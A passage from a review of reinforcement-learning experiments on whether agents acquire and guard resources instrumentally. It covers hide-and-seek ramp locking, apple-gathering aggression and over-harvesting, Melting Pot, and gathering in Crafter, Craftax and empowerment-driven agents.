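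### Locks, box shapes and computing power

Lowering the minimum number of elongated boxes made learning drastically slower, as did giving each agent its own locks instead of letting the team share them. Baker and colleagues give no figures for either slowdown. Elongated boxes probably help because each can close a wider gap. With individual locks, a hider may be unable to move a badly placed box that a teammate has locked. Training a separate network for each agent, instead of one shared network, was also less efficient, but these agents still went through all six stages.

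The amount of computing mattered as well. With the standard batch size of 64,000 short sequences of play, agents needed 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defense, somewhat more than the rough count of 110 million in the sequence above. Halving the batch size barely changed the number of episodes. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged, though OpenAI writes in its own account of the experiment only that these agents didn't reach ramp defense in the allotted number of episodes. They might have done so with longer training.

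Changing the critic, the part of PPO that estimates future reward, had a similar effect. During training, the critic normally received information about the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agent. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of compute never got past stage 3. The seekers learned to use ramps, but the hiders never learned to lock them away. A researcher who ran only this version would have concluded that hide-and-seek teaches agents to build shelters but not to keep tools from their opponents, even though the game and its rewards were the same.

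### When the ramp can't be locked

The quadrant arena also has a different locking rule. Agents can lock boxes but not ramps, so they cannot lock a ramp at the edge. They also lose points for taking objects out of the arena.

Hiders trained under these rules kept the ramp from the seekers by pulling it into the room and then blocking the doors with boxes. This was a new way to achieve the same purpose, as we would expect if keeping the ramp from the seekers is useful under a range of rules. But these agents were newly trained, so we don't know whether hiders from the main arena would have pulled the ramp inside or kept trying to lock it.

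Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, trained agents in another version of the quadrant, with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. In their version, agents can lock the ramp. They also used a different training method, which often starts episodes from positions the agents have reached before. It chooses positions where its estimates of future reward are changing quickly or uncertain. For example, while the hiders were learning to build, it mostly placed them inside the room, where they could practice blocking the door.

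All four stages appeared again, including ramp defense, and the method needed only half as much experience as ordinary self-play. Chen and colleagues report that training converged to a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Denying the seeker the ramp therefore seems to be part of the best way to play in this arena, rather than just a habit that one training run happened to produce.

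### Food in the arena

Baker and colleagues also ran a version in which hiders earned extra points for being close to food pellets in the middle of the arena, provided that the whole team was out of sight. New hiders went through the first four stages and learned to build their forts around the food. They were rewarded directly for getting the food, and the fort was still a means of getting it safely.

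In a harder version, a pellet disappeared when a hider came close, and another appeared somewhere else in a central square. To keep eating safely, the hiders had to enclose the entire square. They learned to do so after 15 billion samples of experience when its sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, and after 45 billion when they were a fifth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, which made the perimeter only 25 percent longer than in the previous case, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

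A third version replaced hiding with a contest over 50 food pellets. The seekers gained 3 points for each pellet they collected, and the hiders lost 3. Baker and colleagues gave the hiders seven elongated boxes and expected them to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

Instead, while the seekers were still unable to move, two hiders pushed them into a corner, and a third brought a box to trap them there. This kept the seekers from the food without the hiders taking control of any of it. Baker and colleagues varied the penalty for hiders who went near the outer walls, and this behavior emerged every time, though it took half as much training without the penalty and twice as much when the penalty applied throughout the episode.

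The hiders could push the seekers into a corner because the rules held the seekers still for the first 100 steps. In this game, that was easier than controlling valuable objects, which is what we might have predicted competing agents would do from the ramp defense. Cornering anyone would have been much harder if both teams had been able to move from the start.

### Frozen agents with extra objects

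Each of these variants required training new agents. Baker and colleagues also tested existing agents without further training. These agents had trained with up to three hiders, two ramps and up to nine boxes, and they were tested in arenas with more of each. The hiders' reward fell only gradually as the number of hiders rose to six or the number of ramps rose to four. Adding boxes had even less effect.

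These agents' design probably helped. They receive the positions, speeds and sizes of the objects in view, so, like the SCoBots that played Pong, they don't have to recognize objects in an image. Their network also processes every box in the same way, however many there are.

Like the Procgen scores, the hiders' reward doesn't show what they did with the extra objects. They may have locked the additional ramps, or locked only two and been lucky with the rest. The seekers were also in unfamiliar arenas, so the hiders might have kept part of their reward because their opponents got worse too.

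These changes also made it harder to build a secure shelter, which gave the hiders more reason to lock things. To test whether hiders keep locking things when it is no longer useful, someone would have to put hiders from stage 6 in an arena where box surfing is impossible or where there are no seekers. If they still spent the preparation phase locking every box, that would be surplus control, like the shields that agents in Monster Gridworld collected after the monsters were gone. Baker and colleagues don't report such a test.

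### Five new tasks

Baker and colleagues tested whether training in hide-and-seek helps agents with other tasks. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that started from a random network and with agents that had trained to explore, with rewards for reaching situations they had rarely encountered.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box in a set of six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both others |
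| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both others |
| Construction from Blueprint | Place boxes on up to four marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Shelter Construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as starting from a random network, but slightly slower |
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes move out of sight and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |

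In four of the tasks, Baker and colleagues reset the last layer of the agent's network and then trained the agent on the new task. In Object Counting, they kept the policy frozen and trained only an added component that read the answer from the agent's memory. These tests measure how much an agent's earlier training helps it learn something new. None of them is a frozen-policy test of behavior or a pure retraining test.

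Shelter Construction is the task most like fort building, so we would most expect an advantage there. The hide-and-seek agents had spent hundreds of millions of episodes enclosing spaces with boxes, yet they learned to enclose a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents with no experience. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were "entangled and difficult to fine-tune," meaning that the ability to build was so closely tied to the rest of the game that the agents couldn't easily reuse it in further training. On tasks where the agents did have an advantage, Baker and colleagues think it came from how the network represents objects, not from skill in handling them.

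Agents from each of the six stages also took the five tests. Memory and navigation improved with training, and in Lock and Return, agents from stage 6 did 20 percent better than agents from stage 1. But in the two building tasks, agents from stage 1, which had never used a tool, did about as well as the others. Resetting the last layer may have erased some of what the later agents had learned. Still, these tests provide no evidence that the hiders had acquired a general tendency to build or to take control of objects.

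### Agents that fly and agents that read

In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) gave the agents the ability to fly. They left out the ramps, because agents that can fly over walls don't need them, and had the hiders block doors and windows instead. The change in how agents move thus removed the resource that the original hiders worked hardest to keep from the seekers.

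Kamal and colleagues trained hiders that learned to block the openings, but they rewarded the hiders for each one they closed, so this behavior was not instrumental. They also trained the hiders on four levels of increasing difficulty. Without these levels, the hiders had learned only to run away after 3.3 million steps. Kamal and colleagues report that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million, but the original figure was 25 million episodes of 240 steps each. Because of the reward for closing openings and the graded levels, their experiment is weak evidence that fort building appears on its own in a new world.

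In the most recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026), one hider prepares the arena and then one seeker takes over. Both use a pretrained model that sees the arena as a video image, acts by writing short programs, and keeps notes for the next round of five games. The hiders built a shelter by round 4, and the seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. *AgentGarten* warns against comparing these numbers directly with the millions of episodes in the original experiment, because the model starts with general knowledge of objects and tools. Its training data may also include accounts of the original experiment, which was widely publicized.

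*AgentGarten* reports no hider that locked or removed a ramp. Ten rounds may have been too few for a hider to try this, since the original hiders learned to do it only after the seekers had become good at using ramps.

### A niche or a general tendency

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, asked whether such work trains agents for one niche or aims to make them able to solve unfamiliar problems. The results on the five transfer tasks suggest that it trains them for a niche. Hiders that had learned to control every box in the arena benefited little from that skill when they had to move boxes for a different purpose.

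But hide-and-seek is better evidence for the broader worry about instrumental goals, that training tends to produce agents that take control of things. The six stages appeared in three runs with different random seeds and in arenas that changed between episodes. Ramp defense also appeared with another research group's training method, and hiders learned a substitute for it when the rules prevented them from locking ramps.

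However, all of these arenas have a similar design. One team's gain is the other's loss, there are only a few useful objects, and the hiders have time to prepare without interference. In most versions, they can also make an object immovable with a single action. Denying objects to an opponent is likely to help in such a world, so its repeated appearance there is little evidence of how often it would help elsewhere. The outer boundary also affected what agents did. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the first versions of the arena had no boundary, and agents could escape by running away forever. The strategies with boxes and ramps came after the researchers had closed off this simpler escape.

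## Competition for apples and over-harvesting when scarcity, maps or partners change

Agents that gather food in the same field can leave each other alone and all do well, unlike opposing teams in hide-and-seek. Researchers can change the food supply, the walls or the other agents to find out when agents start to fight.

These games reward agents for collecting apples. Disabling rivals and guarding territory help only as ways to get more apples, and they are the behaviors to watch when the environment changes.

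### Removing a rival

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple reappears after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Neither agent gains or loses points when this happens, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

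The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a disabled agent stayed out of the game. They trained new agents for 40 million steps and measured how often they fired while both players were in the game. Agents fired more often, and became highly aggressive, when apples were scarce or a disabled rival stayed out for a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where the rate of firing changed with further training, it almost always rose.

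A calculation with made-up numbers shows why both settings matter. Suppose an agent can collect at most one apple every two steps, and the field produces 0.4 apples per step. One agent alone gets all 0.4, while two agents get 0.2 each. An agent that spends ten steps chasing and aiming at its rival forgoes 2 apples. If the rival then stays out for 25 steps, the shooter collects an extra 0.2 × 25 = 5 apples, a net gain of 3. If the rival stays out for only 5 steps, the shooter collects 1 extra apple, a net loss of 1. If the field produces 1.2 apples per step, both agents are already collecting as fast as they can, so neither gains by removing the other.

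In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks fired more. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, so it takes a larger network. In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching their prey together. Cooperation is the harder strategy there, and larger networks made agents more cooperative. Extra capacity seems to have helped agents learn the harder strategy in each game, whether that was aggression or cooperation.

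Agents that discounted later rewards less were also more aggressive, probably because shooting brings reward only later, when the shooter collects apples without interference. An apple twenty steps away is worth 0.82 of an apple now with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.12 with a factor of 0.9. When apples were very plentiful, even the more farsighted agents didn't learn to fight.

Leibo and colleagues also moved trained agents between settings. They paired peaceful agents from fields with many apples and aggressive agents from fields with few, in every combination, and had them play at different levels of apple supply. Where the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent did better by being aggressive, whatever the other did, but two aggressive agents did worse than two peaceful ones. This was nearly a frozen-policy test of aggression, but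 they used it to compare scores and don't report how often the aggressive agents fired once they had plenty of apples.

### Leaving enough to grow back

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the agents take. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes an environment where apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, the chance that an apple reappears in an empty spot depends on how many apples are within two squares of it.

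| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 |

In an isolated patch of five spots shaped like a plus sign, every spot is within two squares of the others. If an agent always leaves three apples, each of the two empty spots has a 0.05 chance of regrowing an apple each step, so the patch yields 0.1 apples per step, or about 100 in a 1,000-step episode. If it always leaves one apple, each of the four empty spots has a 0.01 chance, so the patch yields 0.04 apples per step, or about 40 per episode. If it eats all five, it gets 5 apples and the patch stays bare until the next episode.

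Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone in a small orchard, and it learned to harvest sustainably, with a policy close to the best possible. No rival could take the apples it left. The orchard was also full again at the start of every episode, so the agent could strip it many times and still learn from the next attempt.

Tree Gridworld, which Shah and colleagues designed, has no new episodes. One agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. It gets 1 point for each tree it chops down, and it never stops learning. When n trees are standing and n is less than ten, the chance that a new one appears in the next step is

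r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

Here r_min is a minimum of one in a million, which matters only when there are no trees left.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

The first few trees an agent chops make little difference to the supply. With five trees standing, new ones appear 78 percent as often as with nine. However, an agent that chops the last tree gets 1 point from it, while one that leaves it standing and chops only the new trees that appear gets about 87 points per thousand steps.

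At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. Chopping faster always increased its reward. Its experience therefore fitted "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably." Shah and colleagues trained it in 256 copies of the grid at once, and once it chopped well enough, it felled every tree in most of them. A long period of almost no reward followed. The agent then learned to leave the trees alone when only one to three remained, and the forest recovered. By the end of training, it chopped readily only when there were at least seven trees, and most copies had between six and nine.

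The recovery depended on the minimum regrowth chance of one in a million. Even if all 256 copies were bare, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps, which gave the agent something to learn from. When the researchers set the minimum to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered.

Shah and colleagues count the felling as goal misgeneralization. The agent corrected itself after experiencing a shortage, so one could argue that it simply hadn't finished learning. But it had to cause the shortage to learn from it, and without regrowth it had no chance to use what it learned.

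Their measure of the agent's eagerness to chop provides some further evidence. They took the policy from various points in training and ran it for 200 steps with a fixed number of trees, replacing each felled tree at once, so chopping did no harm even when there was only one tree. Yet with six trees or fewer, the final policy chopped about as little as an agent moving at random. The agent's restraint persisted after it stopped being useful, much as key-collecting did in Keys and Chests. The agent had apparently learned how many trees to leave, and it didn't adjust within 200 steps to trees being replaced immediately.

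### Twelve agents in one orchard

An agent that leaves three apples on a patch can't count on finding them there later if it shares the orchard with other agents. Perolat and colleagues put twelve learning agents in a large open orchard and gave each a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. As in Gathering, hitting a rival earned no points.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents ate whatever apples they came across, and the orchard stayed healthy. They found no benefit in the beam and soon stopped using it. But as they got better at finding apples, they began to strip the orchard. The apples ran out about halfway through an episode, and at the lowest point the agents collected less than half as many as when they acted at random. Their harvest began to recover after about 1,500 episodes and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

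Fighting increased during the recovery. Agents first learned to use the beam when apples were very scarce, to stop rivals from taking the few that remained. Removing rivals also left fewer agents harvesting, which gave the apples time to grow back. For example, if one agent is hit every five steps on average and stays out for 25 steps, about five of the twelve agents are out at any one time. In a version without the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended.

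As training continued, the fighting spread beyond times of scarcity, and agents used the beam when apples were more and more abundant. This could be a habit that spread beyond the situations where it was useful. It may also be worthwhile to remove rivals while there are still plenty of apples, because the orchard can run out and removing them early protects the future supply.

To test whether fighting benefited an agent, Perolat and colleagues combined agents that used the beam with agents that didn't. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent did better by using the beam, however many of the others used it. But the average harvest was highest when seven of the agents didn't use it. Each agent's best choice therefore led to more fighting than was good for the group.

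### One entrance or three

Removing rivals also lets an agent hold territory. In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. This agent stayed in a smaller part of the orchard than the others, kept them out, and harvested its own area sustainably. The other eleven depleted most of the remaining orchard and collected fewer apples than the agent with the beam.

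To see whether territory would form when every agent had a beam, the researchers built maps divided into regions. Three maps had apples in the same places, but the first had one entrance per region, the second had three, and the third had no interior walls. A fourth map also had one entrance per region, but the apples in one region were closer together, so they grew back faster.

Harvests were more unequal on the maps with single entrances. The first agent to learn how to keep the others out could take most of the apples for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up when the regions were equally productive, but never did when one region was richer. On the maps with three entrances or no interior walls, learning early gave an agent no lasting advantage.

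This is good evidence that the layout affects who gets the apples. It is less direct evidence of guarding, because the researchers compared harvests on these maps, not how often agents blocked an entrance. Guarding is still the most likely explanation, given the territory that the lone armed agent held.

In the experiments with maps and apple supply, agents were retrained for each condition. The results show that training tends to produce aggression when there isn't enough food for everyone and removing a rival has a lasting benefit, and exclusion when one agent can hold an entrance. They don't show whether an already trained agent would change its behavior in a new environment, and one that learned to guard a doorway might still stand there after the walls were removed.

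### A familiar orchard with unfamiliar neighbors

A policy that works among agents that trained together may fail among unfamiliar agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of frozen-policy tests for this change, with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

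In Melting Pot, agents can train in a game for as long as the researchers like, but without the *background population*, the other agents used in the tests. In the 2021 experiments, a group of agents trained together for a billion steps. The researchers then stopped training them and mixed them with background agents on the same map. The score is the average return of only the agents being tested. Melting Pot therefore changes the other agents and keeps the physical surroundings the same, whereas Procgen does the reverse.

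One of the games, Commons Harvest, is based on Perolat and colleagues' orchard, but it has sixteen agents and apples grow back more slowly. An empty spot near one apple has a 0.001 chance of regrowing its apple at each step, compared with 0.01 in the earlier orchard, so regrowth takes a whole episode on average. With three or more apples nearby, the chance rises to 0.025. The game has three versions, which differ in how easily agents can protect their apples.

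| Version | Protection | Tested agents and background agents |
|---|---|---|
| Open | None | 14 and 2, or 10 and 6 |
| Closed | One agent can guard a room | 14 and 2, 10 and 6, or 4 and 12 |
| Partnership, cooperative background agents | Two agents can guard a room together | 8 and 8, 12 and 4, or 4 and 12 |
| Partnership, aggressive background agents | Two agents can guard a room together | 14 and 2, 10 and 6, or 4 and 12 |

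In the open version, the background agents fire often and over-harvest, so the other agents have to show restraint while keeping the background agents away from the apples. In the closed version, an agent that holds a room has good reason to harvest the apples there sustainably.

The partnership version requires two agents to trust each other, which the researchers didn't know how to train. Instead, they produced cooperative background agents by penalizing them during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. This in effect turned a shared resource into two private ones. Each agent guarded one entrance and learned to leave enough apples in its own half.

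To find out how high a score was possible in each test, Leibo and colleagues trained extra agents directly in the test scenarios, alongside the same background agents, for up to a billion steps. In the open orchard, these agents did not set the highest score, even though they had trained with the same background agents they were tested with. The researchers attribute this to selfishness, because each agent maximized its own harvest in a game that requires cooperation. Unfamiliar partners are therefore not the only cause of over-harvesting in the open orchard.

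The researchers found the same problem in Clean Up, in which seven agents eat apples that stop growing if a nearby river becomes too dirty. Cleaning the river earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples. Only agents trained to maximize the whole group's average reward did significantly better than random play.

Across all the games, though, agents rewarded for the group's success did worse than selfish ones. In Stag Hunt, agents gain most if they cooperate but risk getting nothing if a partner doesn't. Some of the group-rewarded agents did about as well as selfish agents when training in this game, but scored closer to random play among strangers. They had met only cooperators in training, so agents that didn't cooperate could exploit them. So a change of partners can undermine cooperation as well as selfish behavior.

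A Melting Pot score does not show what happened to the apples. If the tested agents score poorly in the open orchard, they may have stripped it themselves, or the background agents may have taken the apples first. Scores in the Melting Pot contest are similarly ambiguous. On the contest's scale, 0 matches the worst reference agent from *Melting Pot 2.0* and 1 matches the best. An entry above 1 has beaten the best reference agent, which may itself have over-harvested. *Beyond the high score* (2025) uses the contest results to estimate separate abilities related to cooperation.

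Two recent papers change more than the partners. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes a method that trains agents on five of six Melting Pot games, including Clean Up, and tests them on the sixth. This test is harder because the rules are new to the agents too. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies over-harvesting in groups of language-model agents.

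### Fragile or well adapted

An agent has little to gain from fighting in a rich field with no doorways to guard, and agents trained in such places fought less or gained no lasting advantage from keeping others out. A designer can make the behavior much less common by adding apples or entrances. This apparent fragility is expected if the behavior is instrumental, because it should then depend on whether it benefits the agent. A drive to acquire should have produced fighting in rich fields too.

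"Well adapted" describes the training process better than any particular agent. The researchers got peaceful agents in Gathering by training new ones with more apples, and didn't show that existing agents became more peaceful. The best available evidence here about a frozen policy is the final agent in Tree Gridworld, which kept to its old rule when the supply of trees changed. That rule happened to be cautious, but an agent with an equally rigid rule for removing rivals would keep removing them even when there was enough for everyone.

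Behavior can also serve an agent's own reward well and still harm the group, as the fighting in the orchard did. Changing the rules for sharing might help more than changing the agents. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) investigates whether a learned planner can sustain a shared resource by deciding how to divide what grows back, without controlling how individuals use their shares.

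Researchers could easily use Gathering to test whether aggression outlasts scarcity. They could train agents with few apples, stop their learning, add apples and count how often they fire. If the agents stopped firing but still harvested well, they would have learned to fight only when food was short. Moving peaceful agents from a rich field to a poor one would be less informative, since they might stay peaceful only because they had never learned to aim.

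## Crafter: gathering materials in worlds that are generated anew each episode

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Most materials in the game are useful only once the agent has made them into something else. Every episode takes place in a new world, so agents have to learn to gather wood, stone and coal without relying on a familiar map.

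### Twenty-two achievements

Each world is a grid of 64 by 64 squares with forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees only the 63 squares around it and a display of its health, food, water, rest and inventory. It has to eat, drink, sleep and survive attacks by zombies and skeletons. An episode ends when its health runs out or after 10,000 steps.

The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, placing a table and defeating a zombie. The agent earns 1 point only the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. It also gains or loses 0.1 points for each health point it regains or loses. Many achievements depend on others. Collecting a diamond, for example, requires an iron pickaxe, which the agent makes from wood, coal and iron near a table and a furnace. Building the furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe.

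Gathering is therefore partly rewarded and partly instrumental. According to *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of games for testing language models, a furnace takes eight stones. Collecting the first stone earns a point as an achievement, but collecting the other seven earns nothing in itself. Any stones the agent never uses are surplus.

In Procgen, researchers had to decide how many levels to train on. Crafter generates a new world for each episode, so agents can't raise their scores by memorizing where the trees are. The worlds still come from one generator and follow the same rules, so ore is always in the mountains and a tree always gives wood.

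Hafner trained agents for a million steps and recorded the share of episodes in which they collected each material at least once. DreamerV2 learns a model of the game and uses it to plan.

| Player | Wood | Stone | Coal | Iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 24.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO | 83.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| DreamerV2 | 92.7% | 42.7% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Human experts | 100% | 100% | 86% | 53% |

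The agents' figures include their earliest training episodes, so they understate what the agents could do by the end.

When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, the agent learned to dig caves and close the entrances with stones at night. Sometimes it also planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit. Guarding this food supply is the most acquisitive behavior in the experiment. Eating a plant earns a point only once, so a large plantation mainly helps the agent survive. Hafner describes these plantations but doesn't count them, so we don't know whether the agent planted more than it could eat.

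Researchers usually report a single Crafter score, which combines the success rates of all 22 achievements:

S = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i. The logarithm gives more weight to rare achievements. Collecting diamonds in 1 percent of episodes instead of none adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the sum, while collecting wood in 95 percent instead of 90 adds only 0.05. Collecting one piece of wood in an episode counts the same as collecting fifty.

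### Redrawn trees and scarcer coal

In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) drew three new versions of trees, stones, coal, cows, zombies and skeletons, and varied the numbers of all these objects except stones. Hafner's generator keeps both the appearance and the numbers constant. The table gives average numbers per world in the most extreme settings, which the paper calls "easy" and "hard" and the table calls "rich" and "poor."

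| World | Trees | Coal | Cows | Zombies | Skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 764 | 206 | 100 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Normal | 189 | 50 | 26 | 15 | 9.5 |
| Poor | 52 | 12.5 | 6 | 60 | 38 |

They compared six agents, all trained with PPO for a million steps. Two had ordinary image networks, one much larger than the other, and two more added memory to these networks. The last two were "object-centric," with networks designed to pick out separate objects in the picture. The next table gives the agents' Crafter scores. The first two columns of scores are for agents trained in normal worlds.

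| Agent | Normal worlds | Objects with a new look | Trained in rich worlds, tested in normal ones | Trained in rich worlds, tested in poor ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 10.3 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Larger network | 11.6 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Standard network with memory | 10.4 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Larger network with memory | 12.1 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 3.4 |
| Object-centric, self-attention | 11.1 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
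| Object-centric, cross-attention | 10.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 4.2 |

The agents scored 24 to 44 percent lower when some objects were redrawn. An agent that doesn't recognize a tree can collect wood only by accident, and without wood it can't make any tools. The drop seems to be a capability failure. Stanić and colleagues attribute the remaining points to chance and to objects that still looked the same, such as water and iron. Agents that had trained with all four looks in equal numbers lost little or nothing, so the redrawn objects don't make the game much harder to learn. But when each new look made up only 1 percent of the objects in training, the standard network did no better than if it had never seen the new looks.

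The largest losses came when agents moved from rich worlds to poor ones, but these losses are hard to interpret. The poor worlds had about a fifteenth as many trees and twenty times as many zombies. Stanić and colleagues didn't train any agents in poor worlds, so we don't know whether agents trained there would have done better. The transferred agents may also have known how to gather but died before they could.

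The move from rich to normal worlds is easier to judge because we can compare these agents with ones trained in normal worlds. Five of the six did 12 to 19 percent worse than the same kind of agent trained in normal worlds, while the self-attention agent did better. When the training worlds had only twice the usual resources and half the enemies, most agents did at least as well in normal worlds as those trained there. Training with plentiful materials is therefore not always a handicap, and it may even help by giving agents more practice with tools.

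Stanić and colleagues report only the total score for these tests, so their results don't measure how much the agents gathered. An agent in a rich world may have gathered far more wood than it needed, or exactly enough. The game counts everything the agent carries, so researchers could check this without changing anything.

There are two reasons to expect less hoarding here than in Keys and Chests. Stanić and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, so a 20-step detour reduces the value of the next reward by 64 percent, compared with 2 percent at the 0.999 used in Keys and Chests. The agents also relied on the display of what they were carrying. Training without it lowered the standard network's score from 10.3 to 6.9. An agent that uses this display can learn to stop gathering when it has enough, though the scores don't show whether these agents did.

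### When stone gives diamonds

In all of these worlds, trees still give wood, whatever their appearance or number. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes the rules themselves. In one example, mining stone yields diamonds, and a table takes two diamonds to build. In other worlds, cows attack, lava is harmless, or trees grow near sand. An automatic check ensures that every achievement remains possible, so an agent never needs, for instance, a wooden pickaxe to get its first piece of wood.

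PPO and DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, trained separately in each of seven altered worlds, for a million steps per world. All the methods tested, including agents based on language models, did worse there than in ordinary Crafter. The reinforcement-learning agents had never played by the old rules, so their worse results aren't evidence that a learned habit failed to adapt. The altered games may just be harder to learn in a million steps.

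Tang and colleagues also trained DreamerV3 agents in ordinary Crafter and then ran them in the altered worlds, which is closer to a frozen-policy test of new rules. But they measured reward, the share of achievements unlocked and the Crafter score. None of these would show whether an agent that needed stone kept mining it after stone began to yield diamonds, or how many diamonds the agent carried by the end.

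### Craftax

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster. PPO reached about 90 percent of the maximum reward in Craftax-Classic after a billion steps. The paper also introduced a harder game, Craftax, with nine floors and 65 achievements, where harder achievements earn more points. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, no trained algorithm was known to have gone beyond the first four floors.

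The game reshuffles the effects of its potion colors in every episode, so an agent has to find out by trial and error which colors are worth collecting. Matthews and colleagues report rewards and achievements, which don't show whether any agent learned to do this.

Matthews and colleagues measured how often agents collected diamonds in altered levels. They trained some agents with a version of ACCEL, a method that edits training levels. Each edit swapped two squares of the map, one of them always near the starting point, so a swap could put a diamond within easy reach. These agents collected diamonds in more than 30 percent of the edited levels but only 7 percent of normal ones. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the edited levels may simply have been easier. If so, the agents could have been just as good at finding diamonds in both.

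Another result suggests that agents gather what their rewards make worthwhile. The best agents in Craftax, trained by PPO with memory, spent more time underground, where achievements earned more reward, and ignored eating plants. They apparently didn't need plantations like those Hafner saw. The comparison is imperfect because the training method, map and rewards all differed.

### Rewarding an agent for having options

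All the agents so far had a task, and any gathering that earned no points was a means to completing it. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, gave their agents no task. They instead rewarded them for reaching situations from which they could bring about many different outcomes. The usual measure of this is *empowerment*, which they define for a state s as

E(s) = max over π of I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s)

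Z is a *skill*, a way of behaving that the agent picks at random from its repertoire when it is in state s. S₊ is a state it reaches later, with nearer states counting for more. The policy π determines what the agent does for each skill, and the maximum is over all such policies. I is *mutual information*, which measures how much we learn about the skill from seeing the outcome:

I(Z; S₊) = H(Z) − H(Z | S₊)

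Here H(Z) is our uncertainty about which skill the agent picked, and H(Z | S₊) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the outcome. If every skill leads to the same outcome, we learn nothing about the skill from seeing it, and empowerment is zero. If the agent can reliably produce n different outcomes, empowerment is at least log₂ n bits.

Suppose an agent stands at a table with no trees in reach. It can make at most one pickaxe and one sword, and each takes one piece of wood. With no wood, it can't change anything, so it has 0 bits of empowerment. With one piece, it can make a pickaxe, a sword or neither, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With two pieces, it can also make both, which gives 2 bits. A third piece adds nothing, so rewarding empowerment gives an agent a reason to gather, but not necessarily without limit.

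Nobody can calculate empowerment exactly in a world as large as Crafter, so Ji and colleagues estimate it. One policy has 100 steps to reach an empowered state. A second policy then carries out a randomly chosen skill for up to 900 steps, and another network predicts which skill it was from the results. If these predictions are accurate for skills that start in a particular state, that state has a high estimated empowerment, and the first policy gets a higher reward for reaching it.

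### Tools and houses without a task

After a billion steps in Craftax-Classic, these agents unlocked seven or eight of the 22 achievements per episode. The best figure Ji and colleagues cite for earlier methods without a task reward is about 5.5. With the same amount of experience, PPO with the ordinary reward reached 90 percent of the maximum, equivalent to about 20 achievements.

The agents gathered wood and saplings, built a table, and made tools. They also avoided or killed zombies and skeletons, and surrounded themselves with plants and tables in what Ji and colleagues call a "house." The researchers show examples of building from all five training runs, but they selected the episodes and don't report how often it happened. It is hard to tell from a few pictures whether an agent built a shelter on purpose or placed objects that happened to surround it.

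The researchers also trained agents that were rewarded only for staying alive. These agents learned to survive but not to craft anything complex, so avoiding death doesn't by itself explain the crafting.

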